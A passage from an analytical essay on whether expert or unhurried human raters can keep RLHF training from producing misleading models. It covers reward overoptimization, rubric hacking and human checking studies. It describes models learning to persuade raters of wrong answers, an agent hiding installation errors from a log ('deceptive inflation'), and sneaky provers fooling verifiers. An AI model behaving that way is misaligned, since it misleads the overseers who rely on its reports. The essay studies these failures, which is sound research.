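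The researchers say they hid the passages to imitate real supervision, in which people with limited time cannot check a long article against every answer. This is partly reasonable, since their own raters had time to read only a fraction of each passage. But those raters could search the page for a quotation or read the text around a suspicious claim, and the reward model could do neither. The judges who supplied the data for the task-specific reward had no time limit. According to the critics, they were limited instead by not having the full story, which the debate study had compensated for with aids such as a tool for verifying quotations. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, who supplied the data for the general reward, had written their own prompts and could see everything in them.

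The reply also doesn't explain why the trained model couldn't read most of the passage. Wen and colleagues cite debate experiments in which the judge has less information than the debaters. Those experiments imitate a situation that worries many safety researchers, where an AI has more information than the person supervising it. To reproduce that situation, the trained model should have had the whole passage and the reward model little or none of it. Instead, neither could read most of the text, so for most questions the trained model had no information the reward model lacked, and therefore none to misrepresent.

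In their favour, Wen and colleagues report that correctness rose when they rewarded the reading model only for right answers, so their training code could teach it something. A small rise is compatible with the critics' figures, which allow for scores a few points above chance.

The two sides also disagree about disclosure. The critics write that the missing text is "not actually mentioned anywhere in the paper". An appendix table by Wen and colleagues does list the task-specific reward model's inputs without the passage. But the table also leaves the passage out of the trained model's inputs, although that model did receive the opening, so a reader could easily take the omission for shorthand. The paper's main text describes a "standard RLHF pipeline", and later writers have accepted that description. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how a model's behaviour can jump when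 its reward changes, cites the experiment as evidence of a "performance illusion" inherent in standard pipelines, a claim the experiment cannot support on the reading task.

### Expertise without the evidence

If the reading result depended on what information the reward model was given, better raters would not have prevented it. Knowledge of publishing might help someone judge a claim about open-access journals without the article, but even an expert would need the story to know whether the Belphins are robots or aliens.

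Giving expert raters the full text and all the time they wanted would not have been enough either, because a reward model that lacked the story would still have been trained on their verdicts. It could have learned what kinds of argument experts tend to approve, but not whether a particular argument was true to its source, so training would have rewarded arguments that merely resembled the approved kind. Casper and colleagues' example of the robotic hand shows the same problem with evaluators who see only part of the evidence. A developer who pays for expert judgment also has to give the reward model the material the experts used.

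The raters in the experiment did have the passages, so their time limit is still relevant despite the critique. The critique explains why training pushed the model towards persuasion, while haste may explain why the persuasion worked on raters who could have checked the passages.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll also limit their doubts to feedback from hired annotators, which they call "importantly different" from the reactions of ordinary users. They accept that companies' products have already learned to mislead people by optimising those reactions. They don't explain the difference, but an employer can give annotators instructions, source documents and time to check, while a user who clicks a thumbs-up is usually reacting to how an answer seemed. The Chatbot Arena votes behind the general reward are closer to user feedback. Experts hired by a developer to rate answers would be annotators, and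 the critics consider the experiment a poor guide to how often training on annotators' ratings produces a misleading model.

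## How training against an evaluator finds the errors it misses

Every evaluator approves some wrong answers, and the general argument against expert evaluators is that training will steer a model towards those answers. This argument does not depend on the 2024 experiment, where cut-off passages left the reading model little to learn except persuasion. Simple arithmetic supports part of it, but the rest depends on conditions that hold only for some tasks.

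### What approval lets through

Suppose a share *p* of a model's outputs is correct. An evaluator approves a correct output with probability *s* and a wrong one with probability *f*, the false positive rate. The wrong share of the approved outputs is then

*(1 − p)f / [(1 − p)f + ps]*

The table gives this share for an evaluator that approves 90% of correct outputs (*s* = 0.9). The hurried readers in the 2024 experiment had a false positive rate of about 47% before the model was trained with the general reward. The 5% rate is assumed for a careful expert.

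| | Hurried evaluator (*f* = 47%) | Careful expert (*f* = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right half the time (*p* = 50%) | 34% | 5% |
| Model is rarely right (*p* = 5%) | 91% | 51% |

The expert does far better in both rows. But on the hard task, about half of what she approves is wrong, because the model gives 19 wrong answers for every right one. Approval multiplies the ratio of wrong to right answers by *f/s*, which for the expert is 0.05/0.9, or one eighteenth. This turns 19 to 1 into roughly 1 to 1. We can therefore infer little about the quality of approved work from an evaluator's error rate unless we also know how often the model gets such tasks right.

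Training applies this filter repeatedly. In an idealised version, the developer trains the model to imitate the outputs the expert approved, asks the expert to judge the new outputs, and repeats. If the expert were equally likely to miss any mistake, the share of wrong outputs on the hard task would fall with each round, from 95% to 51%, then to 6%, then to less than 1%.

Some mistakes are harder to catch than others. Suppose instead that the expert misses half of the wrong outputs of one kind, which make up a tenth of all wrong outputs, and always catches the rest. Her false positive rate is still 5% (0.1 × 0.5). After one round of selection, the only wrong outputs left are of that kind, so her false positive rate on the new outputs is 50%. She judges as she did before, but the mix of mistakes has changed. Real training moves in smaller steps and leaves some of the other mistakes, so the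 rate would rise gradually toward 50%.

A higher false positive rate does not by itself mean the model has become worse. The expert still approves 90% of correct answers, so they keep increasing relative to the mistakes in her blind spot, though more slowly. Over the next three rounds, the share of answers that are wrong would fall from 51% to 37%, then 25%, then 15%.

Wrong answers persist on questions the model can't answer correctly. If these make up 40% of the questions, training on them can only change which kind of wrong answer the model gives, and it will favor the kind the expert most often misses. Even if the model gets everything else right, 27% of the outputs she approves will be wrong, compared with less than 4% if she missed every kind of mistake 5% of the time.

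Training can exploit an evaluator's blind spot only if the model sometimes makes mistakes that fall into it, since training cannot reinforce an answer that never appears. Those mistakes must also win more approval than any better answer the model can give to the same question. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a testing environment to study when evaluator biases are exploited. They plant known biases in an AI system that scores another model's answers, then examine how easily training discovers each bias and how far it can exploit it.

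### Why random mistakes do less harm

Training can exploit an evaluator's mistakes when something about the answer predicts them. If a tired expert approves wrong answers at random, nothing about those answers predicts the mistakes, so a model cannot learn to cause more of them.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formal version of this point. Let an output's score be its true quality *X* plus independent noise *Z*. If both follow a normal distribution, each extra point of score brings on average

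*Var(X) / [Var(X) + Var(Z)]*

points of true quality, where Var is the variance, a measure of how widely a quantity is spread. When the noise varies as much as the quality does, half of any gain in score is real. If nine raters judge each output independently and the developer averages their scores, the noise variance falls to a ninth and 90% of the gain is real. The fraction is always positive, so on these assumptions selecting harder for a high score always improves true quality. Noise wastes some of the effort but does not turn training against the developer.

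Collecting more ratings does not remove a systematic bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the reward a developer would get from unlimited ratings, with no sampling noise. If raters on the whole favour answers that agree with the user's stated view, that reward also favours agreement, and optimizing against it strengthens the bias. A panel of experts can be biased too, through shared training or a shared idea of what a competent answer looks like.

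### When the evaluator cannot see what happened

An evaluator who sees only part of what a model did, like the raters who watched the simulated robotic hand, may misjudge it even with unlimited time and expertise. Leon Lang, Davis Foote and colleagues study this case mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Their evaluator sees a partial record of a model's behaviour, forms a belief about what probably happened, and rates the behaviour based on that belief. Training then maximises how good the behaviour looks to her, which can differ from how good it is.

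One of their examples is an AI agent that installs software while the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can skip a package called CUDA, install it normally, or install it with an added instruction that discards error messages. If a normal installation fails, an error message appears in the log. When the log contains no message about CUDA, the evaluator cannot tell whether the agent skipped the package or tried, failed and hid the error. If she thinks hiding is unlikely, she will rate a log with no error message above one that has one, and training will teach the agent to hide its errors. Rereading the log would not help her, because it does not show which of the two happened.

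Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation". It occurs when the evaluator overestimates the trained model's results by more than she would overestimate those of the truly best behaviour, and the model's behaviour also looks better to her than the best behaviour would. Neither condition requires an intention to deceive. Scott Emmons, a co-author, illustrated the idea on Daniel Filan's podcast, in the episode *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, with a child who is told to clean the house and sweeps the dirt under the couch. He added that the definition deliberately covers habits a system picks up by trial and error, whether or not it can reason about what people believe.

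The main theorem covers cases where the best behaviour is not the one that looks best to the evaluator. The trained model must then show deceptive inflation, a fault the paper calls "overjustification", or both. Overjustification means making the work worse in order to show the evaluator that it is going well, for example by filling the log with detail she does not want. The theorem assumes that a given situation always produces the same record, and that training has unlimited comparisons and reaches its ideal end point. It establishes which behaviour training rewards when the evaluator sees only part of the evidence, but not how often real training produces that behaviour.

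Expertise still matters in this setting because an experienced administrator would be more suspicious of a silent log than a beginner would. In the paper's simulations with artificial evaluators, the agent stopped hiding errors once the evaluator's suspicion reached the threshold the theory predicted. But a very suspicious evaluator also led one simulated agent to attempt an installation it should have skipped, because skipping it would have left a silent log.

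One remedy the paper mentions is to combine a few expensive ratings from people who see everything with many cheap ones from people who see only part. In the software example, someone would have to inspect the computer as well as the log.

### What a reward model makes of expert ratings

The reward model that stands in for the experts during training adds errors of its own, and training can exploit those as well.

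Gao and colleagues measured this effect in 2022 on models from the GPT-3 family. They needed far more ratings than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels and then optimized a language model against each of them. The smaller reward model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and later fell, which the researchers call over-optimization.

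With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

*R(d) = d(α − β log d)*

Here *d* is the distance training has moved the model from its starting point. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The number *α* sets the size of the early gains, and *β* sets how quickly they run out. The gold score peaks at *d = e^(α/β − 1)*. At about 2.7 times that distance, it has fallen back to its starting value, although the score the developer sees is still rising.

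With larger reward models, the gold score rose further before it began to fall. *α* stayed nearly the same at every size, while *β* shrank smoothly as the reward model grew. Even a modest fall in *β* moves the peak noticeably, because *β* appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak's distance. With invented values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.5, the gold score peaks at a distance of 2.7, after rising by 1.4. If *β* falls to 0.4, it peaks at 4.5, after rising by 1.8. A larger language model started from a higher gold score but peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller one.

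More labels also helped, which makes it harder to replace crowdworkers with experts. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely did better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the results substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times didn't help. Two thousand comparisons take about 330 hours at ten minutes each, but 8,000 hours if an expert spends half a day on each.

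A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between better labels and a reward model that reproduces them more accurately. Newer reward models may need fewer labels than those of 2022. But as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out, Gao and colleagues did not find a clear law for the amount of data, so their results do not show how best to divide the budget.

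In their experiment, the gold model's opinion was the truth by definition. They name this as the experiment's main limitation, since real labellers may choose answers that only appear to match what they want. The decline they measured is what would happen if the raters made no mistakes, and blind spots in the experts' own judgment would add to it.

The problem persists in some newer methods that train the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula describes these methods well, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for true quality.

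Today's reward models are better but still biased. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that even leading ones remain prone to sycophancy (favouring answers that agree with the user), overconfidence, and a preference for the writing style of particular models.

Correcting biases one at a time may only replace one problem with another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Neither the overconfidence nor the drop in accuracy appeared when they trained it without the penalty.

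Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases of this kind and found that none came with the evidence needed to show that the bias had gone rather than moved elsewhere. They also proved that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot supply that evidence. A developer has to train the model on the corrected reward and then check its output for several biases at once. Similarly, if a developer discovers one expert blind spot and penalises the model for exploiting it, the model could start exploiting another that nobody has described yet.

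### Expert knowledge written down as rubrics

Experts can also contribute by writing rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer to a particular question should contain or avoid. An AI judge compares each of the model's answers with the checklist, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of the items the judge ticks. This helps the skeptics' case, because the experts can think for as long as they like before training begins. But they have to write the checklist before seeing what training will produce.

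In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways this can go wrong. The judge may mark a rubric item as satisfied when it isn't, or the rubric may leave out something that matters. They trained models on medical and scientific questions using rubrics from RubricHub, a large, automatically generated collection. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the reward in some runs and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. A panel of three still stronger models checked the results.

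At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the items that the judge had newly begun to tick and measured what share the whole panel rejected:

| | Weak judge, start to end of training | Strong judge, range during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19–28% |

This result supports the skeptics more than the general argument would suggest. The strong judge made fewer mistakes than the weak judge, and its error rate did not rise during training. Its remaining mistakes were similar in kind to the weak judge's, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement. Longer training might have made these mistakes more common, and the researchers ran each setup only once.

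The rubrics caused problems even with the strong judge. In medicine, the panel preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it didn't. Training had made the answers more complete (by about one point on a seven-point scale) but less accurate (by 0.85 points) and much less concise (by 2.9).

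About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or for leaving things out. The imbalance is understandable, because people can easily list facts that an answer should mention but can't list every way it might mislead.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes part of the damage to the way rubrics add up points. Its baseline model, also trained on RubricHub's medical rubrics, raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text.

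A test on the untrained model's answers shows why such replies earned higher rewards. Adding the name of one relevant item raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as rewording an answer could change it. A model could therefore get a higher reward by dropping the advice and mentioning an extra item.

The researchers then grouped related items and gave credit only if an answer satisfied the whole group and avoided a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. Trained this way, the model scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, up from 26.0 but still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Its rubric score also rose slightly. Imitation training on the same data, without reinforcement learning, left the model above its starting point. So the damage came from optimizing against the sum of the rubric items, not from the material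 in the rubrics.

Models have also learned to exploit grading based on rubrics written by physicians, not just machine-made ones like RubricHub's. *MetaRubric* (2026) trained on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with physicians' rubrics, and used small OpenAI models as judges. The training reward rose while the score from three stronger judges fell. Part of the reward was credit for requirements that the answers had omitted entirely. The small judges had misapplied the physicians' criteria. The stronger judges used the same criteria, so the result is better evidence of flaws in the small judges than in the physicians' rubrics.

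Other results are more encouraging. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), training on rubrics also raised the scores from judges that had a reference answer but not the rubric. The gains were small (from 0.743 to 0.755 on one measure). In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model on writing tasks but preferred the untrained one in medicine.

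AI systems gave the final verdicts in all of these studies. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel agreed with human experts about as closely as experts agree with one another, but it could still miss the same errors as the judges it was checking.

Developers are also trying to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) omits a random selection of rubric items at each training step, so the model never trains twice on the same checklist. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training.

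### A few careful labels

Shlegeris's proposal to buy fewer, more expensive labels depends on whether a reward model can learn from a small number of careful judgments what makes an answer right, and apply this to answers no expert has seen.

*ClinAlign* (2026) offers some support. Models trained on physician-edited rubrics did better on several benchmarks than models trained on the unedited drafts, partly, according to the paper, because the physicians had removed vague items that a model could exploit. The researchers then condensed the rubrics into general principles. On the same 7,034 questions, rubrics based on these principles worked about as well as the physicians' own. Adding such rubrics for 16,872 more questions improved results further, so the physicians' work carried over to questions they had not handled. But the benchmarks also relied on rubrics or AI judges, so higher scores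 do not rule out mistakes that both the training rubrics and the benchmarks would miss.

A small set of careful labels can teach a reward model to reject a misleading answer only if the set contains the same kind of mistake or a similar one. Experts who label a model's early outputs may never see the mistakes that become common later.

### Retraining the evaluator

A developer can also collect new labels as the model changes and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their formula. If training covers a distance *d* in *k* equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, the final gold score is higher by

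*β d log k*

The benefit grows slowly, since a hundred stages add only twice as much as ten. This figure comes from a calculation, not an experiment, and the calculation makes simplifying assumptions, including that the fresh labels are always correct. Experts who label the new outputs will correct mistakes that only the reward model was making, but they will again approve the mistakes they can't recognize themselves.

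Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tested a more elaborate form of retraining on grade-school mathematics. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, judged whether each was right. The prover earned reward for correct and convincing solutions in its helpful role, and for wrong but convincing ones in its sneaky role. In each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from all the earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones that had fooled previous verifiers, and then trained the prover against it.

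The verifiers became harder to fool. When the researchers trained separate attackers against them, the attackers needed more and more steps to find a convincing wrong solution. Larger verifiers resisted better. After the first round, no attack succeeded within the time allowed against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power, while attacks on one with a thousandth worked until the fourth round.

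However, a verifier as large as the prover did not improve from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself, although they cannot rule out poor training settings. If similarity is the cause, an evaluator needs different weaknesses from the model's as well as greater ability.

The researchers also gave human contractors up to 45 seconds to check each solution. Over successive rounds, the contractors judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately. The result for sneaky solutions comes from a pilot study with some design flaws. If it holds, mistakes that fooled a small AI verifier also became harder for hurried people to spot. The study did not test mathematicians or anyone with more time.

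The method needs problems with known answers, because the researchers used those answers in every round to decide which solutions were wrong. Grade-school mathematics provides such answers, and so do programs with thorough tests. If only experts' opinions determine which solutions are correct, the experts will label a sneaky solution that fools them as correct, and the new verifier will learn to accept it.

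Experts without an answer key may still discover a blind spot. A mistake that appears once in a thousand answers is easy to overlook, but once training makes it common, someone may notice the pattern or see its consequences. Retraining works if someone notices the mistake before people rely on the answers.

### When honesty is the easiest way to score

The skeptics' best reply was that right answers may be the easier way to win approval. In the example of the expert with a blind spot, this was true whenever the model could produce a right answer, because she approved 90% of right answers and only 50% of the mistakes she tended to miss. The advantage of right answers grows as evaluators get better at recognising good work and as models become more capable at the tasks.

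This reply fails when a correct answer is much harder to produce than one that only looks correct, and the reward does not reflect the difference. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the example of a rubric that awards equal points for correctly deciding how urgent a case is and for reminding the patient to drink water. The decision takes clinical reasoning that a small model often lacks, while the reminder is very easy to add. A doctor who gave one overall verdict could mark the answer down for getting the decision wrong, whatever else it contained.

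When a question is beyond the model's ability, the honest answer is that it does not know. Whether training encourages that answer depends on how the expert scores it. If she always rejects it, the model scores higher on average by giving a wrong answer in her blind spot, which she approves half the time. Saying that it does not know becomes the better choice once it earns more than half the credit of an approved answer.

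## What more time changes

Researchers can test whether haste explains the 2024 result by giving the same raters more time but no new training.

More time would most likely help on the reading task, because raters can read only about a fifth of an average passage in three minutes. They didn't read most of the text that could have exposed a wrong answer, unless a keyword search led them to it.

### The same readers with and without a limit

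*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) measured how much a time limit affects readers' answers. It recruited 45 annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short tasks, using a reading test that fewer than a third of applicants passed. The same pool did both a speeded and an untimed job. In the speeded job, annotators studied a question and its four options for as long as they liked, then had 45 seconds to skim or search the passage and choose an answer. In the untimed job, they read the whole passage and answered 20 questions about it.

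With 45 seconds, people chose the right option 48.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Without a time limit, they agreed with the gold label 91.2% of the time.

Part of this gap came from how the questions were written and labeled. Question writers earned a bonus when most speeded annotators got a question wrong and the untimed ones agreed on the answer. The untimed annotators' votes also helped set the gold label. But accuracy stayed high when three new annotators answered 367 of the questions. Their majority vote matched the gold label 93.5% of the time.

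Speeded annotators' accuracy also rose with practice, from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, under the same time limit. Pang and colleagues think the annotators developed better ways of searching. On check questions that a keyword search or a little common sense could settle, the annotators were right 83.8% of the time. A short limit therefore reduces accuracy most when the evidence is spread through the text or uses different words from the question.

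The untimed annotators took 50 to 60 minutes over each set of 20 questions, or two and a half to three minutes per question including the reading. That is no longer than the raters in the 2024 experiment were allowed per question, but the untimed annotators had the advantage of reading the passage once for all 20 questions. A developer could get much of the benefit of unhurried reading at the same cost per verdict by giving each rater a batch of answers about one document, though this only works when many answers share a source.

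However, these annotators worked out their answers from the text alone, whereas raters in the 2024 experiment also saw a model's argument for one option. An untimed reader who kept to the answer she would have reached on her own would accept roughly one wrong answer in ten. Pang and colleagues' data cannot show whether she would keep to it after reading a good argument for a different answer.

The 2024 experiment offers some indirect evidence that hasty feedback is not what makes a model misleading. Wen and colleagues trained one reading model on quick public votes and another on untimed judges' verdicts, and the false positive rate rose by about the same amount for both, 23.5 and 24.1 points. If haste were the cause, the model trained on quick votes should have become much more misleading than the other.

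This is suggestive at best. Neither reward model was given the passage, so it could learn little more about the truth from careful verdicts than from careless ones. The two sets of feedback also covered different subjects, and both rises are imprecisely estimated. The comparison concerns haste among the people who supplied the training feedback, because the raters who judged the finished models were equally hurried in both cases.

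### More minutes or better tests

The students who checked programs also used nearly all of their ten minutes, but how they would have used more time matters more than how much they had. Suppose a faulty program passes 90% of simple tests but only 20% of demanding ones. Four more simple tests would expose the fault about a third of the time (1 − 0.9⁴), while one demanding test would expose it 80% of the time. Extra minutes would help a rater who used them to work out the right output for a large input or to trace the program line by line. Tangled code takes longer to trace, but a patient programmer can usually do it.

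For problems like these, a developer can also reuse work that someone else took the time to do. The contest problems came with tests written by people with no time limit. As with the shared passage, the slow work only has to be done once, and a computer can then run all the tests on any new program very quickly.

Open-ended work rarely comes with such tests, and evaluators still get little time to judge it. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) measures how well AI systems complete remote-work projects by comparing their results with a human's finished version. Its evaluators were to spend no more than 20 minutes judging one AI result, or 30 minutes comparing two. The researchers expect evaluation to take longer as AI work becomes more complex and closer to complete, so evaluators will in effect be increasingly rushed if the limits stay the same.

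### Experiments that assigned the time

People who choose how long to spend on a judgment tend to spend longer on the hard ones, so comparing their quick and slow judgments reveals little about the effect of extra time. To measure that effect, an experiment has to set the time limit.

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) varied how long 47 crowdworkers had to judge each case. They predicted whether a student would pass or fail a class from ten facts, such as absences and past failures, while seeing an AI's prediction. They first practised on 15 cases, learning the right answer after each. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate, which was true of the practice cases but not of the later ones. Each person then judged 36 cases in four blocks, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case. The order of the time limits was random, and nobody could move on early.

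In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction. Participants rejected these planted errors 48% of the time with 10 seconds, the shortest time limit, and 67% of the time with 25 seconds, the longest. Each extra second raised the rejection rate by an estimated one percentage point or so, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8.

In the other 28 cases, participants disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, whatever the time limit. The AI must have made seven errors of its own in these cases, because 15 of the 36 predictions shown were wrong (58.3% accuracy) and only eight of those errors were planted. Even if every disagreement had fallen on those seven, participants would have rejected only about 40% of them, and there is no sign that more time helped.

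The researchers attribute this to participants knowing no more than the AI about these cases. Some of the students may also have been impossible to predict. Either way, more time helped people catch the errors they were equipped to see, which the researchers had chosen for that reason.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, varied the time available to specialists. Their 28 participants, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. After a two-week break, they estimated the same images again with an AI's figure beside each one. In both rounds, half the images had a 10-second countdown and the rest had no time limit.

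| | No limit | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Reliance on the AI (0 = ignored, 1 = adopted) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct judgments overturned by a wrong AI | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |

Reliance here is how much a specialist changed her estimate between rounds, divided by the sum of that change and the remaining distance between her estimate and the AI's. The countdown caused a small but statistically significant increase in reliance (p = 0.017). But specialists without a time limit still moved about halfway to the AI's estimate. Moving toward it was often sensible, since the AI's advice made their estimates more accurate on average.

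Wrong advice from the AI did harm. Rosbach and colleagues found that in about 7% of judgments, with or without the countdown, a specialist first put the sample on the correct side of 25%, the threshold for a common genetic test, and then followed the AI to the wrong side. This figure is a share of all judgments, including those where the AI was right, so it cannot be compared with a false positive rate. Some of the reversals might also have happened without the AI, because a second look at the same image can produce a different estimate, and no group did the second round unaided.

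When specialists followed the AI to the wrong side, their average error was 27.8 points under the countdown and 19.4 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made these mistakes more severe. But each group had only 19 cases, and the errors varied widely, so chance could easily explain the gap.

Removing the countdown lowered reliance by 0.06. Reliance was also 0.06 lower with each step up the study's four-step scale of professional experience, which runs from under five years to over fifteen. The comparison is rough, since researchers can't assign experience at random, but it suggests that the countdown mattered less than a whole career of experience.

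Earlier work on time pressure is also inconclusive. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied more on automation when time was short and another in which they relied less. Neither of the experiments described here used a system that argued for its answer in words. A written argument might become more persuasive on a second reading, whereas a bare prediction contains little to persuade a rater who takes more time.

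Financial incentives do not necessarily help either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who faced higher stakes took longer over their decisions but deferred more often to wrong AI recommendations. The increase in deference was only a trend, and participants chose their own pace, so the study does not show that the extra time caused it.

### Half an hour with the web

More time lets a rater look things up, but that may not make up for a lack of expertise. Rein and colleagues (2023) tested this with *GPQA*, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Skilled people from outside the field averaged more than half an hour per question, with free use of the web. They got 34% right, when guessing would have given them 25%. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the subject got 65%.

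More time closed most of the gap on QuALITY, where a passage written for the general public contained everything a reader needed. On these science questions, the non-experts still scored only nine points above chance with more time. Rein and colleagues set out to write questions that a web search would not settle, so their result shows that such questions exist but not how common they are in ordinary work. Nobody in the study saw a model's answer, so it measures how well people answer questions, which is not quite the same as how well they check answers.

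Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) did study checking in *Confirmation bias*. They hired 106 freelancers to judge 48 two-option questions each, on surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first gave a probability for each option. They then read an answer with reasoning from an early version of GPT-4 and gave new probabilities. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and gave final probabilities. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew only that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

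On average, research roughly doubled the odds that participants gave to the correct option, but it also made them more confident in GPT-4's answer when that answer was wrong. Over the whole process, they moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, so they could tell the difference to some extent. Confidence in wrong answers still rose in a later group of 39 participants, who earned a $15 bonus for nearly every question they got right.

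Half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had suggested for checking its own answer. They ended up 73% accurate, and the others 74%. Each participant spent around 16 hours on research, at 20 minutes a question, but someone who accepted every answer unread would have scored 75%.

Checking can reasonably make a rater more confident in a particular wrong answer, but it should lower her confidence in wrong answers on average. Suppose a wrong answer contains ten claims, nine of them true, and a rater who starts out 75% sure of the answer checks five claims at random. Half the time she will miss the false claim, and the five confirmed claims will justify raising her confidence to about 86%. The other half of the time she will find the false claim and reject the answer, so her average confidence in wrong answers should fall to about 43% in this example. The participants'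 average confidence rose instead. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became surer of the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims leading up to it. Misleading or misunderstood web pages could also have raised their confidence.

A further ten people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They were also 73% accurate, so on average the AI's answer added almost nothing to 20 minutes of searching. But their scores varied much more than those of the 106 participants who had seen the AI's answers. Two of the ten got 88% and 90%, better than all of the 106, and two got 50% and 58%. The scores of the 106 clustered around GPT-4's own accuracy, as one would expect if most of them ended up agreeing with it. Ten people are too few to establish this difference in spread, and Recchia and colleagues did not assign them at random.

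If seeing the AI's answer first misleads raters, they could do their research and commit to an answer of their own before they see it. There is little evidence that this helps people in a hurry. In an earlier experiment described in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in emergency medicine, people under time pressure were about equally accurate whether they saw the AI's recommendation before or after making their own decision, but they worked faster when they saw it before.

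The experiment by Recchia and colleagues is weaker evidence about the effect of time itself. Everyone did the research, so there is no group with five minutes or two hours to compare them with. The later participants were allowed to go past 20 minutes, but few did. Also, nobody had trained the model to win over these raters. In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues limit their negative findings to the simple methods and settings they tried. They also call for experiments on whether extra time makes people better or worse at checking when their starting belief is wrong.

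### Slow to find or impossible to recognise

A simple model separates what time can fix from what it cannot. Let *k* be the share of wrong answers whose fault a rater would recognise if she came across it, and let *τ* be the average time it takes her to come across it. If she is equally likely to find it in any given minute, her false positive rate after *t* minutes is

*f(t) = 1 − k(1 − e^(−t/τ))*

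More time brings the rate down towards 1 − *k* and no further. Training can therefore raise the false positive rate in two ways. It can favour errors that take longer to find, which increases *τ*, or errors that the rater does not recognise, which lowers *k*. With invented numbers:

| | *k* | *τ* | False positive rate after 3 minutes | After 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 5 minutes | 59% | 10% |
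| After training, errors slower to find | 90% | 10 minutes | 77% | 14% |
| After training, errors harder to recognise | 50% | 5 minutes | 77% | 50% |

After three minutes, the two trained models look equally misleading. After thirty minutes, a rater accepts far fewer of one model's wrong answers but still accepts half of the other's. Wen and colleagues used only one time limit for each task, so their results fit either row.

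The wrong answers they describe include both sorts. An invented statistic about open-access journals only takes time to find, because anyone who reads the passage will discover that it isn't there. A rater can also catch a genuine line quoted out of context by reading the rest of the story. Enough varied tests would expose many of the faulty programs, but a rater who doesn't know which inputs make them fail may never write the right test. The argument about hybrid journals contained a false step that its rater read and found reasonable, so she might well have accepted it again on a second reading.

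The model overstates the benefit of more time, because in it a rater who has not yet found the fault is no worse off for having looked. But the freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers became more confident in the wrong ones as they worked. For raters like them, the false positive rate could level off well above 1 − *k*, or even rise.

With longer time limits, the same wages also buy fewer verdicts. Shared reading and reusable tests make it cheaper to catch errors that take time to find, but they don't help with errors that the rater looks at and accepts.

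## What expert knowledge changes

Expert knowledge might help raters catch errors that they would otherwise accept no matter how much time they had. It raised scores on GPQA's science questions, but those tested how well people answer questions, not how well they judge answers. More direct evidence comes from studies in which experts and lay raters judged the same outputs. However, several of these studies treat the experts' own verdicts as the correct ones, so they cannot detect the experts' mistakes.

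### Professional translators and the crowd

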